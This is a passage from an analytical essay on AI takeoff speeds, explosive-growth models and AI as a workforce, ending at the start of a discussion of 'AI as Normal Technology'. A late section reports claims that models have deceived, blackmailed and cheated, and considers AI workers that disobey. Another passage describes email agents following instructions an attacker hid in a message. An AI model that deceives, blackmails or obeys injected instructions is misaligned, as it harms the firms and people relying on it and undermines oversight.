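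The term "slow takeoff" has long confused people, because a slow takeoff can still be rapid. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point, though nobody would want to ski down it. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

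Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are fairly close relatives of ours, yet a group of them can't do anything like what a group of humans can. If AI just short of human level were as little use for human work as chimpanzees are, there would be little warning. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will make each version of AI as useful as they can. He granted that nuclear weapons had arrived abruptly. Although he argued against a fast takeoff, he gave it about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

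The answer about chimpanzees is a persuasive account of what engineers will build, but Christiano's definition measures output, and AI raises output only when people use it. Suppose hospitals and firms need ten years to absorb each generation of AI, while laboratories need two years to build the next. Superhuman AI could then arrive before output had ever doubled within a four-year period. This would count as a fast takeoff even though AI had improved smoothly. Christiano's forecast therefore depends as much on diffusion as on invention, but in his short version he says about diffusion only that a weaker AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy.

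### When the workforce can be built

The claim that growth could reach 30% a year comes from fairly standard economics with one assumption changed. At the 2017 conference on the economics of AI, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had modelled AI as the latest form of automation, and found that automating research could raise growth or even make it accelerate without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set out the reasoning with numbers. They begin with a textbook formula:

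output = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. Firms can buy more capital, but if they double *K* alone, output rises by only 23%, because there are no extra workers to run the machines. Growth from investment therefore fades unless technology improves. Doubling both *L* and *K* doubles output, but firms cannot produce more workers by investing.

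If an AI system can do a worker's job, firms can buy *L* as well. Doubling both inputs then doubles output, which pays for the next doubling, and growth no longer fades. How fast it is depends on how much of its income society invests and what an AI worker costs to build. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year, with no improvement in technology at all, if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of income invested)^(10/7)

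They estimated the cost of an AI worker from the amount of computing the human brain does. At 2023 hardware prices, their central figure was about $15,000, and investing 20% of income would be enough, a share that rich countries have often invested. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest their entire income. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots, which many jobs would require.

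Adding research makes growth accelerate. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the research effort does not double the level of technology. An estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues implies that, in the long run, technology rises in proportion to research effort raised to the power 0.32. If society can accumulate inputs whose exponents in the formula add up to *β*, growth accelerates when

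*β* + 0.32 > 1

Without AI workers, capital is the only such input and *β* is about 0.3. The sum is 0.62, and growth settles down. With AI workers, *β* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling all the inputs then eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, so each round of investment is proportionally larger than the last. Taken literally, the model predicts that output will reach infinity on a finite date. That can't happen, so a limit the model omits, such as land or energy, must eventually slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think output can grow a lot before then, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use.

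Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found the same mechanism in history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. World economic growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, having first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE. But from about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke this feedback loop. AI could restore the loop by taking the place of the additional people.

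A simple curve fitted to this history reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson gave that extrapolation only some weight, and also considered the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years, for which the data are much better. He concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation followed by such growth was about as likely as not. In the most thorough survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert was 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the experts were shown only twentieth-century growth rates and were not asked about explosive growth.

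### How much does the last task matter?

The obvious objection is that AI won't be able to do everything, and that each task left to people will limit the value of all the other improvements.

Economists describe the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for the lack of another. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, which comes from research on capital and labour in the United States. This range is only a rough guide, because substitution between capital and labour in general differs from substitution between tasks.

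An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, because output then follows a simple rule:

1 ÷ output = the average, over all tasks, of (1 ÷ input to the task)

Suppose each task starts with one unit of labour, so that output is 1. AI then automates a share *b* of the tasks and supplies unlimited amounts of them. For those tasks, 1 ÷ input falls to zero. The workers who did them move to the remaining tasks, which make up a share 1 − *b* of the total, so each remaining task now gets 1/(1 − *b*) units of labour. The average is therefore (1 − *b*) × (1 − *b*), and

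output = 1/(1 − *b*)²

Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating nine tenths multiplies it by 100. Output grows partly because fewer tasks remain to limit it, and partly because displaced workers move to those tasks. If they can't move, the multiples fall to 2 and 10.

"Unlimited" is doing a lot of work here. If machines supply only *m* times the original input to each automated task, the result becomes

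output = 1 ÷ [*b*/*m* + (1 − *b*)²]

| Share of tasks automated | 10 times the original input | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 7.3 | 14 | 16 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 53 | 100 |

The quantity of machines hardly matters when AI has automated half of all tasks, because people are the main constraint, but it matters enormously when AI has automated nine tenths. Even the tenfold gain in the bottom row requires machines that do nine times as much work as the whole human workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a few percent of the number of human workers. Whatever AI can do, the hundredfold gain therefore requires a vast expansion of chip factories and power supply.

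These are also one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A hundredfold increase takes about 17 years at 30% growth a year, but spread over a century it requires less than 5% a year.

But growth would be uneven over that century. If AI automates 1% of the original tasks every year and the supply of machines is unlimited, output rises by 2% in the first year, 4% in the fifty-first, 23% in the ninety-first and more than 30% two years later. Growth accelerates because automating a task raises output more when fewer bottlenecks remain. So in this model, fifty years of ordinary growth would not be evidence against a later explosion.

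The elasticity matters too. With unlimited machines the general formula is

output = [1/(1 − *b*)]^(1/(1 − elasticity))

If the elasticity is one third and a quarter of tasks stay with people, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could well prevent explosive growth. They think this scenario could occur if AI proved hard to control and people insisted on keeping the important decisions, though they consider both numbers pessimistic. They also think regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for decades. They cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during its industrial revolution. Smugglers took out both until Britain abandoned the bans in the 1840s. The example is fair evidence that secrets are hard to keep, but it is less convincing about AI in hospitals and courts, where a government needs to control only what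 happens at home.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combined these pieces in a three-part simulation that anyone can run with their own assumptions.

The first part turns investment into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, AI can do a larger share of tasks as developers put more effective compute into training and running it. The third combines the work done by AI with human labor, capital and natural resources to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses the investments that will give people the most consumption over time.

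GATE predicts growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year while automation is under way. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that annual growth can pass 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% usually requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of them. The 20% result surprised them, but the formula above helps explain it. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks could multiply output by roughly 2.5, as much as five years of growth at 20%.

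They then tried to slow growth in the model. They cut the apparent returns from research by 90%, assumed investors saw an even chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and prevented displaced workers from moving to other work. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. Twelve percent is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

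By default, the model also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, reasoning that workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so automating their work sooner would justify enormous spending. But it could just as well mean that investors know something the model leaves out, a possibility Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

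The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), explains that the model ignores progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth. The model also ignores data shortages, which would slow growth, and treats physical tasks like any others. It assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing power. Potlogea and Ho confirm that a task counts as automated once AI is capable of doing it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. GATE is therefore useful for studying how far bottlenecks between tasks restrain growth, which is less than many economists suppose, but it is almost no help in studying slow adoption.

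### Broad automation or automated research?

If AI speeds up growth, it could do so mainly by automating research or by automating work in general. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates AI research first. A month earlier, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI had argued in an essay that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than from research.

They pointed out that research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, much of which comes from giving workers more and better equipment. They also argued that researchers do much besides abstract reasoning, such as running equipment and working with colleagues. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, and would already be doing many of them. On this view, AI will affect the whole economy before any laboratory fully automates its research.

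The essay fits the mathematics well, since AI workers can produce rapid growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's first calculation without any research. It is less convincing about AI research. Writing code and running experiments on computers takes less physical work than most science, so AI could master AI research well before it could do a chemist's job. Automating AI research might add little to output directly, but it could bring forward the date at which AI can do everything else.

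Erdil also expected this to take longer than many of his colleagues did. In another essay that spring, he argued for timelines of several decades and thought it would take about twenty years for AI to be able to do all remote work. He judged that the models of early 2025 still lacked important abilities, and that developing each of these would take far more computing power. He doubted that AI could get around this by improving its own software, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Someone can therefore expect little from AI before 2040 and still expect explosive growth in the 2050s.

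Like the economists who classify AI as a general-purpose technology, Erdil and Barnett expect heavy complementary investment and gains from many industries. In GATE, investment shifts from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres years before it pays off, and building them too quickly raises their cost. These facilities correspond to the infrastructure whose absence once delayed electricity.

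But two other causes of electricity's delay, reorganisation and new skills, are almost absent from these models, which treat an AI worker as an addition to the workforce. The models also do not keep growth near 2%. Electricity gave a fixed number of people a better input to work with, and each general-purpose technology since has helped sustain growth without raising it for long. If AI adds to the number of workers, that record is a much weaker guide to future growth.

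### Weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three economists who had modelled automated research in 2017, took the possibility of explosive growth seriously but still expected much slower growth. In an earlier abstract of his 2026 essay, he called AI "simply the latest of these general purpose technologies" in one sense, but said this time might be different. He calls bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it instantly.

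The formula for bottlenecks supports his view when the automated share is small. If software makes up 2% of the economy and AI makes it unlimited and free, output rises by just 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and that everyone else stays in their jobs.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measured the effects of past automation and used the results to simulate the future. It found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Most past growth came from shifting more tasks to these improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

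If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes do not become infinite until about 2060. These dates are not robust. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written about an earlier draft, quotes a result in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) described a fastest scenario with growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

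Both sides use an elasticity below 1, so bottlenecks alone can't explain why they disagree. Much of the difference comes from how good machines are when they take over a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so the gains come only later, as the machine improves. In Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold example, machines supply unlimited amounts of the task from the start. If a machine's productivity relative to a worker's grows 3% a year, it takes 78 years to become ten times as productive as the worker. If the cost of its work halves every two and a half years, as the price of computing did, a tenfold gain takes about eight years.

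The first assumption suits tractors and looms, which were at first barely better than the people they replaced. It suits AI less well, because a new model may go from being unable to do a task to doing it for a small fraction of the wage, with no period when the costs are equal. But this applies only to tasks that AI can do on a computer. Firms will need robots for physical work, and the cost of robots may fall more like that of tractors.

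Published forecasts differ about as widely as the models do. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) lists estimates by OECD economists that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and an estimate of 0.29 points from a study for the European Central Bank. It also lists Epoch AI's estimate of 30%. Acemoglu's figure was lower than any of these. The small estimates mostly cover about a decade and assume that AI does a limited set of tasks, so they are consistent with explosive growth in the 2050s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) likewise interprets Jones as expecting rapid progress in AI but only modest effects on growth in the medium term.

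AI researchers have expected the last weak links to remain for a long time. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Adoption takes time, but a gap of 69 years is hard to defend if the machines are also better than people at organising adoption. The wording of the questions alone could shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The median date for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, which suggests that few respondents held it firmly.

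Jones adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner even as they delay its benefits. AI has to strengthen nearly every link in the chain to make an economy many times richer, but someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at writing software and mediocre at everything else would add little to growth, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system.

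## 2024–2026: AI as remote workers and a country of geniuses

The models of explosive growth counted an AI worker as one more worker, but left out what employing one would be like. From 2024, people who ran AI companies or had worked at them described this, treating AI as labour instead of equipment. A firm arranges its work around new equipment, but expects a new worker to learn the job and fit in. The benefits of electricity came slowly, largely because firms had to rebuild their factories to suit the motor. If AI can fit in as a worker does, much of that history may not apply to it.

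### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. In it, he predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to do basically any job that people can do remotely.

He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was smart enough to do a good share of many people's work, but that three handicaps kept it from doing so. Like a new hire five minutes into the job, it hadn't read the company's documents or met anyone. It could think only briefly. A person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute would use 240,000 in a 40-hour week, but GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred. It also couldn't use a computer the way an office worker does.

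An AI without these handicaps would be a "drop-in remote worker". In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, it joins a company, is onboarded like a human recruit, messages its colleagues, uses their software and spends weeks completing a large project on its own. Aschenbrenner wrote that earlier models would need "tons of schlep", or tedious work to change procedures and connect systems, while the remote worker would need far less. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished integrating the earlier models, making the economic value of AI jump instead of climbing steadily.

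If firms believe this, they have a reason to wait. Suppose a firm can spend $100,000 and a year fitting today's AI into its work, and would then save $10,000 a month. If a drop-in worker that saves just as much will arrive in eighteen months, the earlier effort saves only an extra $60,000 over six months, so the firm does better to wait. Slow adoption of present AI could therefore partly reflect an expectation that better AI will be easier to adopt.

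A drop-in worker avoids most of the integration work almost by definition, since a system that needed a redesigned workplace would not count as one. But the claim that such a system will exist soon needs evidence. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself gave large error bars and said that developers might run out of training data, or get "merely expert chatbots" instead of coworkers. He also thought that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. But he thought none of this would matter much once AI could automate AI research, because the automated researchers could then work on the remaining problems.

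Companies soon began to describe AI agents as workers. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had begun selling agents called Agentforce the previous autumn, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called them "digital labor". At launch, customers paid $2 per conversation, as they might pay a call centre for each piece of work, rather than a fee for each employee who used the software. In September 2025 Benioff said that Salesforce had cut its own support staff from about 9,000 people to about 5,000.

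But a business that bought Agentforce still had to decide which records the agent could read, which actions it could take and when it should pass a customer to a person. Setting it up was closer to installing equipment than to hiring a drop-in worker, even though it was priced as labour.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined a whole population of such workers. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, defined "powerful AI" as a model, or several models working together, with these properties:

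- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
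- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Dario Amodei described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he was mainly interested in what would happen after it arrived.

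Amodei rejected both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. He proposed treating intelligence as economists treat labour and capital, by asking what it needs to be combined with. His example was an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. He listed five things that could limit what the geniuses achieved.

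The first limit is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human institutions and habits are a fourth limit, and include the legal requirements for clinical trials. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both technologies worked. Finally, physical laws limit what can be built, such as how densely engineers can pack transistors. He expected the geniuses to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics.

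From this he derived his best-known forecast, the "compressed 21st century", in which powerful AI brings 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. This progress would eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or the mRNA vaccine, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The forecast assumes that powerful AI would make such discoveries ten times as often. He argued that talent limits their current rate, because the same few researchers often make several of them, many began as small projects that few people believed in, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could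 use it to edit genes.

He was much more sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Suppose a cure requires four year-long experiments, one after another. A million geniuses would still need at least four years, although they could work on thousands of other cures in the meantime. Clinical trials add further delay, but he argued that they are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

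The weak point is the tenfold increase, which Amodei calls a guess. A few researchers may make several discoveries because they are unusually able, but also because early success brings them money, equipment and the best students. It's easy to see in hindsight that someone could have put CRISPR to use in the 1990s, but biologists then had many other curiosities that led nowhere. The forecast also covers a field in which, as he points out, people generally use new treatments once regulators approve them. Four of his five limits concern how fast AI can discover things or make them work. Only the fifth, human institutions and habits, resembles what delayed the use of electricity, so the essay gives less guidance about how soon an insurance company or a school would change.

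### What a worker would change about the delay

Old plant should matter least for AI of the five causes of electricity's delay. An employer pays wages every month and, unlike the owner of a steam engine, has no large investment to write off, apart from what it spent on training. Some old software still gets in the way. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave the example of a program that checks code before release and has to be rewritten, which the AI can do once someone tells it to.

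The infrastructure still missing is data-centre capacity, which Amodei said takes a year or two to build or reserve. An AI company must therefore guess in advance how fast its customers will adopt AI. He said that if Anthropic bought computing power for 2027 expecting to earn $1 trillion, and then earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. So he buys less than he might need. Doubts about the speed of adoption limit how many AI workers there can be, even if the technology is ready.

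An AI worker that can operate ordinary software needs fewer complementary inventions, because nobody has to build a special version of each program for it. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in about fifteen months, but he still considered unreliable computer use one of the things holding back deployment. Firms also need tools for AI agents that they don't need for people, such as software that records what an agent did and reverses it if necessary.

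Reorganisation is where the framing promises most, and I think it's where the promise is easiest to misread.

 

A firm could add an AI remote worker to an existing team without changing anything else, just as the mill at Taftville put a motor where the steam engine had been. Larger gains may still require reorganizing the work. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes two days of work and eight days of waiting for a doctor's report and a manager's signature. An AI worker a hundred times as fast as a person would cut the total from ten days to just over eight. To reduce it further, the insurer would have to change who signs off on each step.

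People also need different skills. They can instruct a remote worker in ordinary English, but they have to describe the job clearly and recognise bad work. Managers have practised this for years, but many of the people who would have to supervise AI have never managed anyone.

Employing AI also adds difficulties that electric motors never caused. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) lists several, including model errors, gaps in the records that auditors need, and the burden on the people who must be ready to overrule the system. The list is conceptual, and Gondauri and Batiashvili did not measure what any of these difficulties costs a firm.

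Treating AI as a worker raises the question of who is liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A firm that uses AI as labour takes the blame for the AI's mistakes, but it can't discipline the AI or expect it to fear losing its job.

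Trust is harder to build because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 clerks has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will get it wrong, and their colleagues will probably notice. With the same 1% chance, 1,000 copies of one model would also average ten mistakes per rule, but there may be a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong.

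The last is security. An agent that reads email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Giving the agent more access to a firm's systems makes it more useful, but also increases the damage such an attack can do.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Patel doubts that such difficulties explain much. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he calls diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Firms hire people all the time, even though an employer can't be sure how good a candidate is and a recruit takes months to learn the job. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Copies could share what they learned, and a firm that had tested one could hire a thousand more just like it. If AI were as capable as a person, Patel reasons, firms would take it on even more readily than they hire people. They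 haven't, so he concludes that it is not yet as capable.

In his own work, for example, he has tried for years to use language models for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, which ought to suit them well. He rates the results at about seven out of ten, but he still hires people because he can't coach a model over several months as he can an employee.

Amodei agreed that AI was not yet equal to a country of geniuses ("we would know it"), but insisted that diffusion also causes delays. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt new features many months sooner. At the large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase and the product has to pass security checks. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then explain to managers two levels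 down how 3,000 developers will start using it.

This is good evidence because the product is the same in both places, so differences in its ability can't explain the gap. But the gap is only months long. Amodei described two fast exponential curves, one for models' abilities and a later one for their spread through the economy, which he expected to be faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast". As evidence he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Revenue growth measures how quickly customers are buying more, but not how much they gain. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a country of geniuses within one or two years, or possibly five. His forecasts about jobs include a similar delay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expected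 AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, although it might surpass everyone in one or two.

Patel's argument works against the claim that AI can already do whole jobs and is held back only by slow institutions, but not for AI that can do four fifths of a job. Such a system isn't comparable to a recruit, because someone has to separate out the remaining fifth and give it to a person, and that reorganisation takes time. The comparison with hiring also assumes the employment contracts, references and courts that make it reasonably safe to hire a stranger. Societies took a long time to build those, and AI workers don't yet have equivalents.

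Even hiring takes time. Suppose a firm gives jobs to AI only when people leave, and a fifth of its human staff leave each year. People would still hold about half of the jobs after three years and a tenth after ten. A firm that dismisses people can move faster, and new firms can start with AI. But as a rough estimate, diffusion at the speed of hiring would take several years, rather than the four decades that electricity took.

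The two men also disagreed about how much AI models need to learn on the job. Amodei said that few users of Claude Code complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. A model can take in about a million tokens at once, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading, and he thought this might be enough for most purposes. Patel replied that programming is a special case because much of what a newcomer needs to know is in the code. That seems right. A video editor's sense of what an audience likes, for example, is mostly not written down, which is a reason not to assume that other jobs will quickly follow programming.

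### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, a test published in October 2025, comes close to separating missing ability from slow diffusion. It was produced by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. It consists of 240 projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animated videos, simple games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $630.

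An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The test involves no purchasing department or security review, so slow diffusion can't explain a failure.

Almost all the first attempts failed. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each managed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Many submissions were incomplete or of poor quality, and some files would not open. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, later succeeded on nine projects (3.75%). These models are all from 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that their scores are a poor guide to what it can do in December 2026.

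For 2025, though, the results support Patel. Altman's agents had joined the workforce in the sense that firms were using them, but they could not replace a freelancer on most projects. However, an agent that completes nine tenths of a project gets no credit, even if a freelancer could use its work to finish in an afternoon, so agents could score low and still bring large gains as tools. The index also leaves out work that depends on dealing with other people, such as tutoring and managing a team, so a high score would not show that AI could do every remote job.

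### Workers who might disobey

A worker who works alone for weeks on a project has to make decisions that nobody has approved, and may make them badly or refuse the job. So calling AI a workforce, unlike calling it electricity, implies that it is an agent.

In October 2024 Amodei used the country of geniuses mainly to describe what AI could do for people, and set aside the question of its loyalty. By January 2026 he was treating it as a possible enemy. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and can take ten actions for every one that anyone else takes. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

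The adviser would first want to know what the country intends. Its inhabitants might be completely obedient or have motives that people would find alien. If obedient, they would in effect be mercenaries, and terrorists might use them to cause destruction or a dictator to seize power. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work, and its inventions could destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

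Amodei rejects the argument that a machine trained to follow instructions has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. He says that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it. But he also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow goal as that claim assumes.

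Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* doubles the imagined country to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones and so on. He concludes that AI will probably be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power, and that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He therefore opposes treating AI as an ordinary export to "diffuse" around the world, and wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

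This is almost the reverse of Ding's view that a country gains power by spreading a technology through its economy. It also fits poorly with the limits that Amodei listed in 2024. Ten million brilliant drone designers would still need factories, metals and test flights, and a rival with weaker AI and more factories might build more drones. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity, in which armies depended on civilian industry, seems relevant even if the designers are not human.

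On regulation, however, Amodei still reasons from familiar technologies. He thinks the best comparison for now is with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants governments to be able to block a model that fails safety tests, much as they can ground an unsafe aircraft. He adds that the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear materials. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

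An AI worker that always obeys could be dangerous. Amodei also worries about an automated army of drones that would carry out unlawful orders, because trained human soldiers are more likely to object. Governments have always had to rely on people to enforce their orders, and some of those people refuse. Unlike an electric motor, an AI worker could refuse an order or fire on a crowd by itself, so its employer has to be able to trust its judgment, and everyone else has to be able to trust the employer.

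## April 2025: the argument of AI as Normal Technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* in mid-April 2025. Much of the essay depends on the idea that an employer who can't trust an AI worker's judgment could instead limit what the worker can access. Narayanan, a professor at Princeton University, and Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, wrote that they were stating a worldview, and they did not try to answer every objection. The essay still makes an argument, though some of its steps are much better supported than others.

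### Description, prediction and prescription

The description is of AI as it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a tool, and think that regarding it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. (They leave open whether a person might find it helpful to think of a chatbot as, say, an intern.)

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future and transform society over decades. It treats this as the median outcome but attaches no probabilities to it. It does not try to look beyond a world whose AI is far more advanced than that of 2025. The paper compares this limit to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

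Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

An accurate description of the chatbots of April 2025 does little to help predict the agents of 2030. The prescription might also be good advice even if the prediction were wrong, since a government that expects AI to slip out of control has more reason to insist on control. But the prediction depends on the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They therefore predict that AI will behave like earlier technologies if people continue to treat it roughly as they treated those.

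### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between the laboratory and society has its own speed limit, so faster invention can't speed up the whole process by much.

| Stage | What slows it down | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | The field neglected neural networks for decades |
| Innovation | Products have to work reliably in the real world | Self-driving cars took more than two decades |
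| Adoption | People need time to learn and to change their habits | Many adults used generative AI in 2024, but for few of their working hours |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Factories had to be laid out anew for electric power, as David described |

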